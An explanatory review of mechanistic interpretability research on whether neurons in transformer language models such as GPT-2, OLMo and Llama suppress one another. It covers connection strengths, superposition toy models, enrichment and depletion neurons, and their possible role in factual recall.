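# Inhibitory interactions between neurons in transformer language models and their role in factual recall

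## How one neuron can suppress another in a transformer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Much of the computation happens in tens of thousands of small units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with brain cells. Some brain cells lower the activity of others, an effect neuroscientists call inhibition. Whether something similar happens in language models is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes from its weights and activations.

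Suppression between neurons is relevant to how models recall facts, a well-studied ability. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model has to detect that "Space Needle" names a particular thing (entity recognition) and then produce an attribute of it, Seattle (factual recall). Researchers have tied these tasks to particular layers of the network. If neurons in one layer suppress neurons in another, that suppression may partly explain why a task appears in the layer where it does.

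Any inhibition between neurons in a transformer is learned during training rather than built in by design. Looking for it requires an exact account of how one neuron's activity affects another's.

### The parts of the machine

The model converts each input token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, the list has 768 entries. The model keeps one running vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a channel that all layers communicate through and that does no processing itself. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives an equation in which the stream at any point equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier components added.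 One can therefore split a later component's input exactly into contributions from identifiable sources.

Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block consists of heads. Each head compares the current position with itself and earlier positions, gives them weights that sum to one, and copies a transformed mixture of their contents into the current position. The MLP works on each position separately and contains the neurons, typically four for every entry of the stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers.

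A neuron computes its pre-activation by taking the dot product of its input weights with the stream. An activation function then turns the pre-activation into the neuron's activation. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then adds its output weights, multiplied by the activation, to the stream, so it reads from one direction of the stream and writes to another. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the output of an MLP as the sum of each neuron's activation times its output weights.

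Normalisation complicates this, because the model rescales the stream before each block reads it. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. (Some newer models, such as Llama 2, use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction.) Only the division depends on the text, through a single number at each position. The other steps are fixed after training, so one can merge them into the weights of whatever reads the stream.

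After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

### A contribution without a wire

No parameter of the model connects neuron A to neuron B. A adds a vector to the stream, and B, in a later layer, takes a dot product with whatever the stream then contains. Since the stream is a sum, A's share of B's pre-activation comes out as

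**contribution of A to B = a × (w · r) / s**

where *a* is A's activation, *w* is A's output vector, *r* is B's input vector (with the fixed parts of normalisation merged in) and *s* is the normalisation scale at that position. The dot product *w · r* is the connection strength. Elhage and colleagues call the full table of such products between two layers "virtual weights", since they behave like weights although the model never stores them.

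The formula gives A's contribution to B's pre-activation, but the effect on B's activation also depends on B's other inputs. Suppose A's activation is 2, the connection strength is −1.5 and the scale is 1, so that A contributes −3. If B's other inputs add up to 4, B's pre-activation is 1, and under ReLU its activation is also 1. This is inhibition, and removing A would raise B's activation to 4, an effect called disinhibition. If the other inputs add up to 0.5, A lowers B's activation by only 0.5, because ReLU stops at zero. If they add up to less than zero, B's activation is zero with or without A.

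So a negative connection strength shows only that A could inhibit B. For the inhibition to show, A has to be active on a text where B would be active enough without it. Wang makes the same reservation about maps computed from weights, which show potential connections rather than the ones in use. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer. The largest weight from the input token "IN" straight to the output was for the continuation "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. That weight connects a token to an output score, but a large weight between two neurons could also go unused.

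The scale *s* also calls for some caution. All of B's inputs at a position share the same *s*, so it does not affect their ranking, but it varies between texts, which changes the strength of every contribution. Because *s* depends on the stream itself, a neuron with a very large output can raise it and shrink the contributions of all other components to all later neurons at that position. A formula that treats *s* as given does not account for this untargeted suppression. Nor does it account for indirect suppression, in which A excites an intermediate neuron that then inhibits B.

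### Why the sign needs care

In a brain, a neuron's type largely determines whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. In the adult cortex, for instance, a neuron that releases the transmitter GABA inhibits nearly all of its targets. Mathematical models of such networks can therefore classify each synaptic connection as either excitatory or inhibitory, as *Transmission Neural Networks* (2026) does.

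A transformer neuron writes a single vector, which thousands of later neurons read along their own directions. The dot product of that vector with a later neuron's direction is positive for some neurons and negative for others, so the same activity excites some and inhibits others. Transformer neurons therefore have no fixed excitatory or inhibitory type, and one cannot pick out "inhibitory neurons" by inspecting them one at a time.

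A's effect on B also depends on the sign of A's activation. Under ReLU, activations are never negative, but GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU, and many newer models use Swish, which multiplies the pre-activation by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with it. Both functions dip slightly below zero for weakly negative inputs. Swish reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at a pre-activation near −1.28, and returns towards zero as the pre-activation falls further. A can therefore affect B even when A's pre-activation is negative, and if A's activation is slightly negative, a negative connection strength pushes B slightly upwards. Because of the same dip, lowering B's pre-activation from −1.28 to −4 under Swish raises its activation from −0.28 to about −0.07.

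These effects are small in GPT-2. In the gated MLPs of newer models the sign becomes a much bigger issue. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the mechanism for the SwiGLU design, which the Llama and OLMo models use. Each neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector and a linear input vector, and hence two pre-activations. The neuron passes the gate value through Swish and multiplies the result by the linear value:

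**activation = Swish(gate value) × linear value**

The linear value can be strongly negative while the gate value is high, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. Neuron A can therefore interfere with B through either B's gate value or its linear value, with different effects. For example, B might have a gate value of 3 and a linear value of 2 when A is inactive.

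| What A does | B's gate value | B's linear value | B's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| Contributes −4 to the gate value | −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Contributes −4 to the linear value | 3 | −2 | −5.7 |

Closing the gate reduces B's output to nearly zero, while reversing the sign of the linear value leaves B's influence equally strong but in the opposite direction. Both changes lower B's signed activation, but only closing the gate resembles inhibition in the neuroscientific sense.

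In a gated model, a negative connection strength from neuron A to neuron B does not by itself show that A suppresses B. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both a gated neuron's linear input vector and its output vector leaves its behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. But the flip reverses the sign of the neuron's activation and of its connection strength to every later neuron. One therefore has to multiply the connection strength by A's actual activation on a given text, and should check whether the *size* of B's activation shrank. Studies of GPT-2 and other ungated models do not face this ambiguity, so their sign conventions need adjustment before they can be applied to Llama-type models.

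### Which neurons can reach which

Within one pass through the model, A can act on B directly only if A is in an earlier layer. Neurons in the same layer and position take their input from the same vector, and their outputs enter the stream together afterwards, so they cannot affect each other. In biological networks, by contrast, a neuron can even have a synapse onto itself. The 12 layers of GPT-2 small give 66 combinations of an earlier and a later layer, each with 3,072 × 3,072 neuron pairs. Wang scores all 622,854,144 of these candidate pairs.

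Neurons at different positions can also interact, but only through attention and only from earlier positions to later ones. For example, A might write at the word "Needle", and a head in a later layer might copy some of that content to the word "downtown", where B reads it. Because the head transforms what it copies, A's contribution to B through this path can be negative even when the plain formula gives a positive connection strength. A can also change the attention weights so that B receives less of a third component's output, and this effect would not appear in any dot product between *w* and *r*.

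The shortest route from a neuron to neurons at another position depends on the order of the attention and MLP blocks. In the standard layout, the MLP reads the residual stream after the attention block in the same layer has written to it, so a neuron in layer 5 can affect neurons at another position as early as layer 6. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, runs the two blocks in parallel from the same input. Attention still carries the signal to the other position in layer 6, but the first neurons that can read it there are in layer 7.

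### Inhibition, output suppression and erasure

Papers on language models use "suppression" for several effects, and a finding about one of them is easily mistaken for a finding about another.

The effect described so far is called inhibition. For example, neuron A might activate on politicians' names, and a later neuron B might write sports-related content into the stream. A inhibits B if A's contribution keeps B inactive when a politician shares a surname with an athlete. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found evidence of a similar interaction between attention heads in Pythia-160m, a small open model, where an "inhibition head" in layer 6 communicates with a name-copying head in layer 9, mostly over a single narrow channel. Unlike neuron A, which keeps B inactive, the inhibition head changes where the later head attends.

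Output suppression means lowering the score of a possible next token. The arithmetic is the same as before, with the token's column of the unembedding matrix in place of B's input vector, but no other neuron needs to change. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 30 of the open model OLMo-7B that pushes down the token "when" if the stream contains neither "when" nor other time-related predictions. (Scores are the thing to watch here, since probabilities have to sum to one: a neuron that raises the score of "Seattle" makes "Portland" less probable without touching Portland's score.)

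Erasure means cancelling something already in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some MLP neurons have output weights nearly opposite to their input weights, and suggested that these neurons may free up space in the stream by writing the negative of what they read. One neuron in the last MLP of OLMo-7B has such weights for the token "again". No neurons come after it, so anything it removes can affect only the output. When "again" is only weakly present, the dip in Swish gives the neuron a small negative activation, so it strengthens "again" instead of erasing it.

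Earlier in the network, erasure and inhibition overlap. If neuron A cancels a direction that neuron B reads, B's activation falls, and the contribution formula correctly gives a negative number. But a clean erasure returns B, and every later neuron that reads the same direction, to the activation it would have had without the cancelled content. An inhibitory contribution can push B's activation below that level, even when there is nothing to cancel. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what was in the residual stream as well as the weights of A and B.

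### The standard account of factual recall

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the question of which layers are involved in factual recall. Its method, causal tracing, runs the model on a factual prompt, then again with random noise added to the subject's token vectors, which usually prevents the model from answering correctly. Further runs keep the noise but restore one internal state to its original value, to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. MLP outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle-layer MLPs retrieve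 facts about a subject when they process its name, and that attention in high layers later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied the steps of factual recall using about 1,200 queries each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J that the models answered correctly. They blocked attention from the last position to the subject's tokens over a window of several layers. In the middle-to-upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. To see what the subject's vector contained, they converted it into vocabulary tokens at every layer and checked the top 50 against Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", these tokens included Marvel, Stark and armor.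 At the last subject token, the share of related tokens rose towards 50% in deeper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's starting vectors in GPT-2.

In their account, early MLPs add many attributes at once to the representation of the entity's last token. Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the final position, and attention heads in upper layers then extract the attribute that fits. They saw this type of extraction in roughly 70% of predictions. The account differs from the 2022 hypothesis in that early MLPs play a larger role and the extracting heads often store subject-attribute pairings in their own weights.

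Enrichment is a good place to look for inhibition between neurons because it runs through many layers at a single position, so neurons in early layers can act directly on later ones. An early neuron that detects an athlete might suppress neurons that would otherwise add attributes of politicians. Early recognition neurons might also suppress later ones with the same function, in which case recognition would appear confined to early layers as long as the early neurons were working. Neither study could have detected such inhibition, because both intervened on whole states, block outputs or attention links, not on one neuron's effect on another.

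Later work has also amended this account. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that the earliest attention layers in GPT-J have a strong causal effect at the last subject token, probably because the model is assembling a name from several tokens there. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that retrieve attributes using the relation and largely ignore the subject, which helps explain why wrong answers that fit the relation rank high. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that the earliest attention blocks in Qwen-based models contribute more to recall than the MLPs do. Even if researchers firmly established inhibition among early MLP neurons in GPT-2, it might have much less to do with recall in Qwen-based models.

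## Theory and toy models: why a network might use suppression

A language model has to represent far more people, places and phrases than it has neurons or residual stream dimensions. A popular hypothesis, called superposition, is that models give each feature (a property of the input, such as "this is an athlete's name") its own direction, and fit in more features than dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, because when one feature is present, every feature with an overlapping direction also appears slightly present. Learning inhibition could help a network reduce interference, since a negative contribution can cancel this false signal.

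### How packing features creates interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Each feature *x* is usually zero, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network gives feature *i* a vector *Wᵢ*, adds up the vectors of all the features present, and reads each feature back with its own vector:

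**output for feature i = ReLU( |Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )**

The sum over all the other features *j* is the interference, and *bᵢ* is a learned constant. The dot products here serve the same function as connection strengths between transformer neurons.

With five features, two dimensions and each feature present 5% of the time, the network arranged the five vectors as a regular pentagon. For a pentagon of unit vectors, the dot product is 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between vectors further apart. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, its two neighbours receive 0.31 and the other two features receive −0.81. ReLU turns the −0.81 into zero, so it causes no error. The 0.31 produces a false reading unless the constant is negative enough to cancel it. The trained networks learned slightly negative constants, with longer vectors to compensate.

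In a network without ReLU, errors in both directions count, and storing more features than dimensions never helps. With ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is present, and Elhage and colleagues found that their networks used it where possible. Over a wide range of conditions, the networks stored features in opposite pairs, two to a dimension. When both features in a pair are present, however, they cancel. In the pentagon, two features with a dot product of −0.81 would each drop from 1 to 0.19. But if each feature is present in 5% of inputs, two given features occur together in only 0.25%.

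### An inhibitory neuron in a toy network

The same researchers also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, with features now ranging from −1 to 1. The obvious solution uses two ReLU neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. Networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons had to share neurons between features.

In one network of this type, Elhage and colleagues found a pattern they call asymmetric superposition. A single neuron reads feature *a* with weight 2 and feature *b* with weight −½, so its activation is ReLU(2a − ½b). It writes to the output for *a* with weight ½ and to the output for *b* with weight 2. When *b* is −1 and *a* is absent, the activation is ½, which gives *b* the correct output of 1 and adds a small error of 0.25 to *a*. When *a* is 1 and *b* is absent, the activation is 2, which gives *a* the correct output of 1 but gives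 *b* an output of 4 when it should be 0.

A second neuron corrects this error by strongly inhibiting *b*'s output in just those cases. A contribution of −4 would cancel the error exactly, and anything lower would work equally well, because the output ReLU sets negative values to zero. The inhibitor converts harmful positive interference into harmless negative interference. But if *a* and *b* are both 1, and another neuron handles positive values of *b*, the −4 also removes *b*'s true value from the output.

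This is inhibition in the full sense, with *b*'s output unit standing in for a neuron in a later layer. The evidence consists of two instances in one very small network, some of whose other weights the pattern does not explain. Elhage and colleagues themselves call it very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. (A related conjecture, that a neuron which recognises an entity also limits interference, comes up in the section on entity recognition.)

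Superposition also produces negative weights that have no function, such as the −0.81 connections in the pentagon, which are a by-product of fitting five vectors into a plane. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such by-products as a central obstacle to explaining a network as a whole instead of one example at a time. A negative connection between two neurons in a trained model could be a useful inhibitor or a by-product of superposition, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

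### The crossed-names problem

Inhibition can be useful even when there is no interference to clean up. Suppose a "basketball" neuron should be active on Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but not on Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. (The experiments on athletes in a later section involve a much larger version of this problem.) Each name token contributes 1 if present, and attention has already brought both halves of the name to the same position. The simplest candidate is

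**basketball = ReLU(Michael + Tim + Jordan + Duncan − 1)**

which gives 1 for all four names. Different weights cannot fix this. The pre-activations for the two real athletes add up to the same total as those for the two crossed names, because both totals count every token once. If both real names have a positive pre-activation, at least one crossed name must have one too.

Two neurons in an earlier layer solve the problem if each has a connection strength of −1 to the basketball neuron:

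| Name | ReLU(Michael + Duncan − 1) | ReLU(Tim + Jordan − 1) | Basketball neuron, uninhibited | Basketball neuron, inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Inhibition is sufficient for this task but not necessary, because a network without it can do equally well. In this network, the two earlier neurons are ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) and ReLU(Tim + Duncan − 1), each of which detects one real athlete. The basketball neuron reads only these two, with weights of +1. It again outputs 1 for the real names and 0 for the crossed ones, and the network uses the same number of neurons.

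Inhibition doesn't gain an advantage over excitation as names are added, even though crossed names soon outnumber real ones. If 1,000 athletes share no first names or surnames, each can be given a different ten-digit binary label. Twenty inhibitory neurons, two per digit, can then detect every disagreement between the first name's label and the surname's. A crossed name, which pairs one athlete's first name with another's surname, disagrees in at least one digit, so at least one inhibitory neuron silences the basketball neuron. Twenty excitatory neurons can detect agreement instead. A real name activates ten of them and a crossed name at most nine, so a constant of −9 separates the two.

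Theory can establish that an inhibitory circuit would work and how many neurons it would need, but not that a trained model contains one, particularly when an excitatory circuit does the same job with the same number of neurons. In practice, neither circuit needs dedicated neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* describes a one-layer MLP that approximately computes "A and B" for every pair of features, with each neuron contributing to the computation for many pairs.

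The two circuits behave differently under ablation. Removing the "Michael Duncan" neuron from the inhibitory circuit makes the basketball neuron activate on that crossed name but doesn't change its response to Michael Jordan. Removing the "Michael Jordan" neuron from the excitatory circuit stops the basketball neuron from activating on Michael Jordan, a real athlete. The inhibitors are inactive on real names, so testing only real athletes would never reveal them.

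Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) encountered a similar difficulty with vision models. They argue that researchers have studied inhibition far less than excitation, and that standard interpretability tools are poorly suited to studying it because ReLU outputs zero however negative a neuron's input is. They therefore look for images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. "Michael Duncan" is such an input for the basketball neuron, which receives one unit of net excitation from the tokens and one unit of inhibition from the earlier neuron.

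### Networks with competition built in

Some researchers have added suppression to the architecture instead of waiting for training to produce it. The best-known case among language models is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Softmax Linear Units*. Unlike an ordinary MLP, it lets neurons in the same layer affect each other, by multiplying each pre-activation by its softmax share of the whole layer:

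**SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)**

Raising one neuron's pre-activation lowers the softmax share of every other neuron in the layer. Neuroscientists call this kind of suppression between neighbours lateral inhibition. Pre-activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), while (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost unchanged. The activation function was meant to discourage superposition by penalising features that spread over many neurons, and so to make single neurons easier to interpret.

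On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after it. However, SoLU's neurons suppress each other through the denominator of the softmax, which scales all their activations equally. LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of its input, so the denominator no longer affects what the model computes. Any remaining competition has to come from LayerNorm itself, which shrinks all the other activations when one is very large.

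In blind tests, the researchers judged about 60% of neurons interpretable in SoLU models of up to 40 layers, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. At 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. They later lost confidence in this measure, which is based only on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, and they suspect that SoLU hides some features in small activations that LayerNorm then enlarges. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, left the activation function unchanged and trained a separate network to extract features. SoLU is relevant to learned inhibition mainly because forcing all the neurons in a layer to suppress each other indiscriminately reduced performance. That result doesn't settle whether selective inhibition between particular neurons is useful.

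More recent networks with lateral inhibition are not language models. Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, use a fixed rule based on Conway's Game of Life to excite or inhibit each unit in an image classifier according to the average activity around it in the layer's input. The rule made the classifiers more resistant to pixel noise but less accurate on clean images. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, let the average activity of a layer inhibit each of its neurons, as one of seven mechanisms in a small network that learned two artificial tasks. Lateral inhibition had smaller or less consistent effects than homeostasis, which keeps each neuron's activity near a target level. *SpiLiFormer* (2025) subtracts an inhibitory attention vector from an excitatory one, so its inhibition acts between tokens instead of between MLP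 neurons. All three designs build inhibition into the network, so they don't show whether an ordinary language model would learn it.

### Does storing facts require negative weights?

In the standard account of recall, MLPs store facts. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, construct such a store that works without any suppression. Every subject, relation and answer has its own vector at right angles to all the others, and the activation function squares its input. For each possible pairing of a subject with an answer, one neuron reads the subject and any relations that link the two, and writes the answer. Two more neurons per pairing recover a missing relation or subject. All the vectors enter with a coefficient of +1.

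For the query "France" plus "capital", the neuron for France and Paris matches both parts, so its input is 2 and it adds 4 to the score of Paris. Rome gets 1 from the neuron for France and Rome, which matches only the country, and 1 from the neuron for Italy and Rome, which matches only the relation. Paris therefore outscores Rome 4 to 2 without any neuron lowering Rome's score.

The construction avoids suppression by using neurons wastefully. It needs three for every subject-answer pairing, so 200 countries and 200 capitals would take 120,000 neurons, over three times as many as GPT-2 small has. Each vector also needs its own dimension, with no superposition.

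Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, store facts far more compactly. Their neurons are gated, like those in Llama, but without the Swish function. The input weights are random numbers centred on zero, so about half are negative. To store a fact, they multiply each neuron's activation on the fact's key (for example, the subject's vector) by the answer vector and add the result to that neuron's output weights. A query then retrieves a mixture of all the stored answers, each weighted by roughly the square of the similarity between its key and the query.

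The right answer dominates this mixture, and the other answers make up what Garcia and colleagues call cross-talk, which is interference between facts. When keys and answers point evenly in all directions, the right answer beats its closest rival by at least

**1 − C √( F log F / (m d) )**

for *F* facts, *m* neurons, *d* dimensions and a constant *C*. The 1 is the signal and the rest is cross-talk. The number of weights therefore has to grow only in proportion to *F* log *F*, which is the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor. A narrow win is not enough inside a transformer, however, because attention delivers a blurred version of the key. In experiments with a one-layer transformer, the MLP became reliable only once the margin was clearly above zero. An earlier paper, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), had also reported a trade-off between how many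 facts such an MLP can store and how well a transformer can use them.

This compact store uses negative weights, but that does not prove that every compact store needs them. The signs of its weights are random, and the negative ones do not target particular wrong answers. One variant comes closer to deliberate suppression, reducing cross-talk by correcting for correlations between neurons, which amounts to subtracting what different keys have in common. But this correction is part of the output weights and does not involve separate inhibitory neurons. The best hand-built version still needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent, so training finds a more efficient solution that the theory does not yet describe. The analysis also covers only a single MLP layer, where no neuron receives another's output, so inhibition between neurons is impossible in this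 setup.

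## Evidence from the weights

Researchers can compute connection strengths from a trained model's weights without giving the model any text. This takes little compute and covers every neuron, including those that a sample of text might never activate. But it produces an enormous table of positive and negative numbers, many of which may be by-products of superposition.

### How large a connection has to be

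Suppose neuron A has the output weights (1, 0, −1) and a later neuron B has the input weights (−1, 2, 1). Their connection strength is the dot product of these vectors, 1 × (−1) + 0 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = −2, so each unit of A's activation lowers B's pre-activation by 2 when the normalisation scale is 1. To compare pairs whose vectors differ in length, researchers divide the dot product by both lengths, here √2 and √6. This gives the cosine, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same direction). A and B have a cosine of about −0.58.

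That is unremarkable in three dimensions, where two random directions have a cosine of at least this size, positive or negative, 42% of the time. In a high-dimensional space, random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions, which is about 0.02 for a residual stream with 2,560 entries. With four neurons per entry, the neurons in two layers of such a model form about 100 million pairs, and the most extreme cosine among that many random pairs would be about 0.12 in size. A cosine of −0.3 is therefore far beyond chance, but a search through that many pairs would turn up a cosine of −0.1 even if the directions were random. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 entries, the standard deviation is 0.036, and the most extreme cosine among 623 million random pairs would be about 0.22 in size.

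This baseline is too lenient because trained weights are not random directions. If all the neurons in a layer share a direction, many pairs will look aligned for reasons unrelated to the two neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, faced a similar problem when they matched neurons across models by their activity. They compared each match with the best match among random mixtures of a layer's neurons. A similar control would make sense for connection strengths.

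Many weak connections can also together inhibit B strongly, even if no single connection stands out. Suppose 400 neurons are active, each with an activation of 1 and vectors of length 1. If their connections to B are random, with a standard deviation of 0.02, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √400 = 0.4. That is over three times what the single most extreme pair would contribute.

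### Enrichment and depletion neurons

In the largest recent survey of weights, Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosines between each neuron's own weight vectors in 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Yi. Comparing each neuron only with itself avoids a search through pairs of neurons. The cosine between a neuron's linear input and output vectors also avoids the sign ambiguity that affects connections between different gated neurons, because the two sign flips cancel.

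An enrichment neuron writes in roughly the same direction as it reads, so it adds more of what it detects. A depletion neuron writes in roughly the opposite direction, so it removes some of what it detects. Each type has a conditional version, whose gate vector points in a different direction from its output. For example, a conditional depletion neuron might weaken the prediction "review" only when the context calls for a verb. Gerstner and Schütze count two vectors as aligned if the absolute value of their cosine is at least 0.5. In OLMo-7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from the average for random vectors, which is zero, so chance cannot explain the alignments they found.

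The table adds up their counts for the typical and atypical variants of each class in OLMo-7B. Proportional change neurons write along their gate direction, and the linear input determines the sign and size of what they write. Orthogonal output neurons write in directions unrelated to either of their input vectors.

| Class | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
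| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |

The two enrichment classes together outnumber the two depletion classes by about nine to one. Their distribution over layers is fairly consistent across models. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 half do. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between linear input and output weights is positive in the early layers and negative in the last.

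Some models deviate from the smooth version of this pattern. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of the first layer, then almost disappear, then make up about 25% of each layer around layers 11 to 17 of 32. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion neurons make up an unusually high 17% of layer 9 of 16.

Older, ungated models have a different arrangement. In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found most of what Gerstner and Schütze would call depletion neurons in earlier layers. A claim about where suppression occurs in GPT-2 may therefore be wrong for Llama, and vice versa.

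### Do enrichment neurons explain factual recall?

In the standard account of recall, early MLPs add many attributes to an entity's representation. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons add these attributes. These neurons are most common in the early-middle layers, where Geva and colleagues located the process. Their output is similar but not identical to what they detect, as expected of a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". Some individual neurons fit this description, such as one in layer 4 of OLMo-7B that activates on "Massachusetts". The tokens closest to its gate and output vectors include both "Massachusetts" and "Boston".

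The argument depends mostly on location, but a model does many other things in its early-middle layers. The "Massachusetts" neuron is one of a set that the researchers noticed, often because a neuron activated strongly on a particular name, so it is weak evidence about the other 120,000 or so. In the later layers, the enrichment neurons they studied reinforced an existing prediction, such as "review", without adding a related concept. The cosine between a neuron's input and output vectors cannot by itself distinguish reinforcing a prediction from adding a related concept. If the cosine is 0.6, only 36% of the output's squared length lies along the direction that the neuron reads, and the rest could hold an attribute or something unrelated.

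Both Qwen2.5 models in the survey have the usual surplus of conditional enrichment neurons in early-middle layers, but Choe and colleagues found that early attention blocks contribute more to recall than MLPs do in Qwen-based models. The presence of these neurons is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on MLPs for recall. Gerstner and Schütze present a link between these neurons and recall as a hypothesis, which they planned to test by ablating the neurons.

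### Why depletion is not the same as inhibition

Depletion neurons look like natural candidates for inhibitors, but a neuron's own cosine reveals nothing about which later neurons it affects. Suppose two neurons both read the direction (1, 0, 0). The depletion neuron writes (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and the enrichment neuron writes (0.8, −0.6, 0). With both at an activation of 1 and a normalisation scale of 1, they make the following contributions to three later neurons:

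| Later neuron's input weights | From the depletion neuron | From the enrichment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The depletion neuron can inhibit one of these neurons, has no effect on another and excites the third. The enrichment neuron can inhibit the third. Counting depletion neurons is therefore not a way to count inhibitory neurons, and inhibition isn't necessarily rare in early layers just because enrichment predominates there.

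The cosine also doesn't determine the amount of depletion. For example, when an ungated ReLU neuron has no bias term and its output vector points exactly opposite to its input vector, the fraction it removes of what it detects while active is the product of the two vectors' lengths divided by the normalisation scale. If the lengths are 2 and 1.5, it removes 60% at a scale of 5 but only 15% at a scale of 20. At a scale of 2 it would remove 150%, and the negative amount left would inhibit later neurons that read the direction. Because the scale varies with the text, the same weights can cause partial erasure on one text and inhibition on another.

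### Alignment between different neurons

In the MIT master's thesis *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) measured the cosine similarity between every neuron's output weights and every neuron's input weights in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J. Kearney expected each neuron's output to align best with the inputs of neurons in the next few layers, and less well with those further on. Instead, most layers' outputs aligned best with inputs in the same layer, and often with the input of the same neuron.

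Neurons in the same layer cannot read each other's output within one forward pass, so these strong alignments do not transmit signals between them. Kearney calls self-aligned neurons "preserve" neurons if they write in the direction they read and "erase" neurons if they write in the opposite direction. These are the ungated counterparts of enrichment and depletion neurons. Like Elhage and colleagues, Kearney suggests that erase neurons free up space in the residual stream. On this explanation, preserve neurons strengthen important directions that other neurons' output would otherwise drown out.

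To test this, Kearney measured a few neurons of each type in layer 1 of GPT-2 on the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts. Adding an erase neuron's output to the stream tended to make the values along its direction less spread out and closer to zero. The MLP's total output along a preserve neuron's direction closely followed the value already in the stream. Leaving out the preserve neuron made this correlation disappear or turn negative. A negative correlation implies that the rest of the layer's output opposed the value already there and that the preserve neuron more than offset it.

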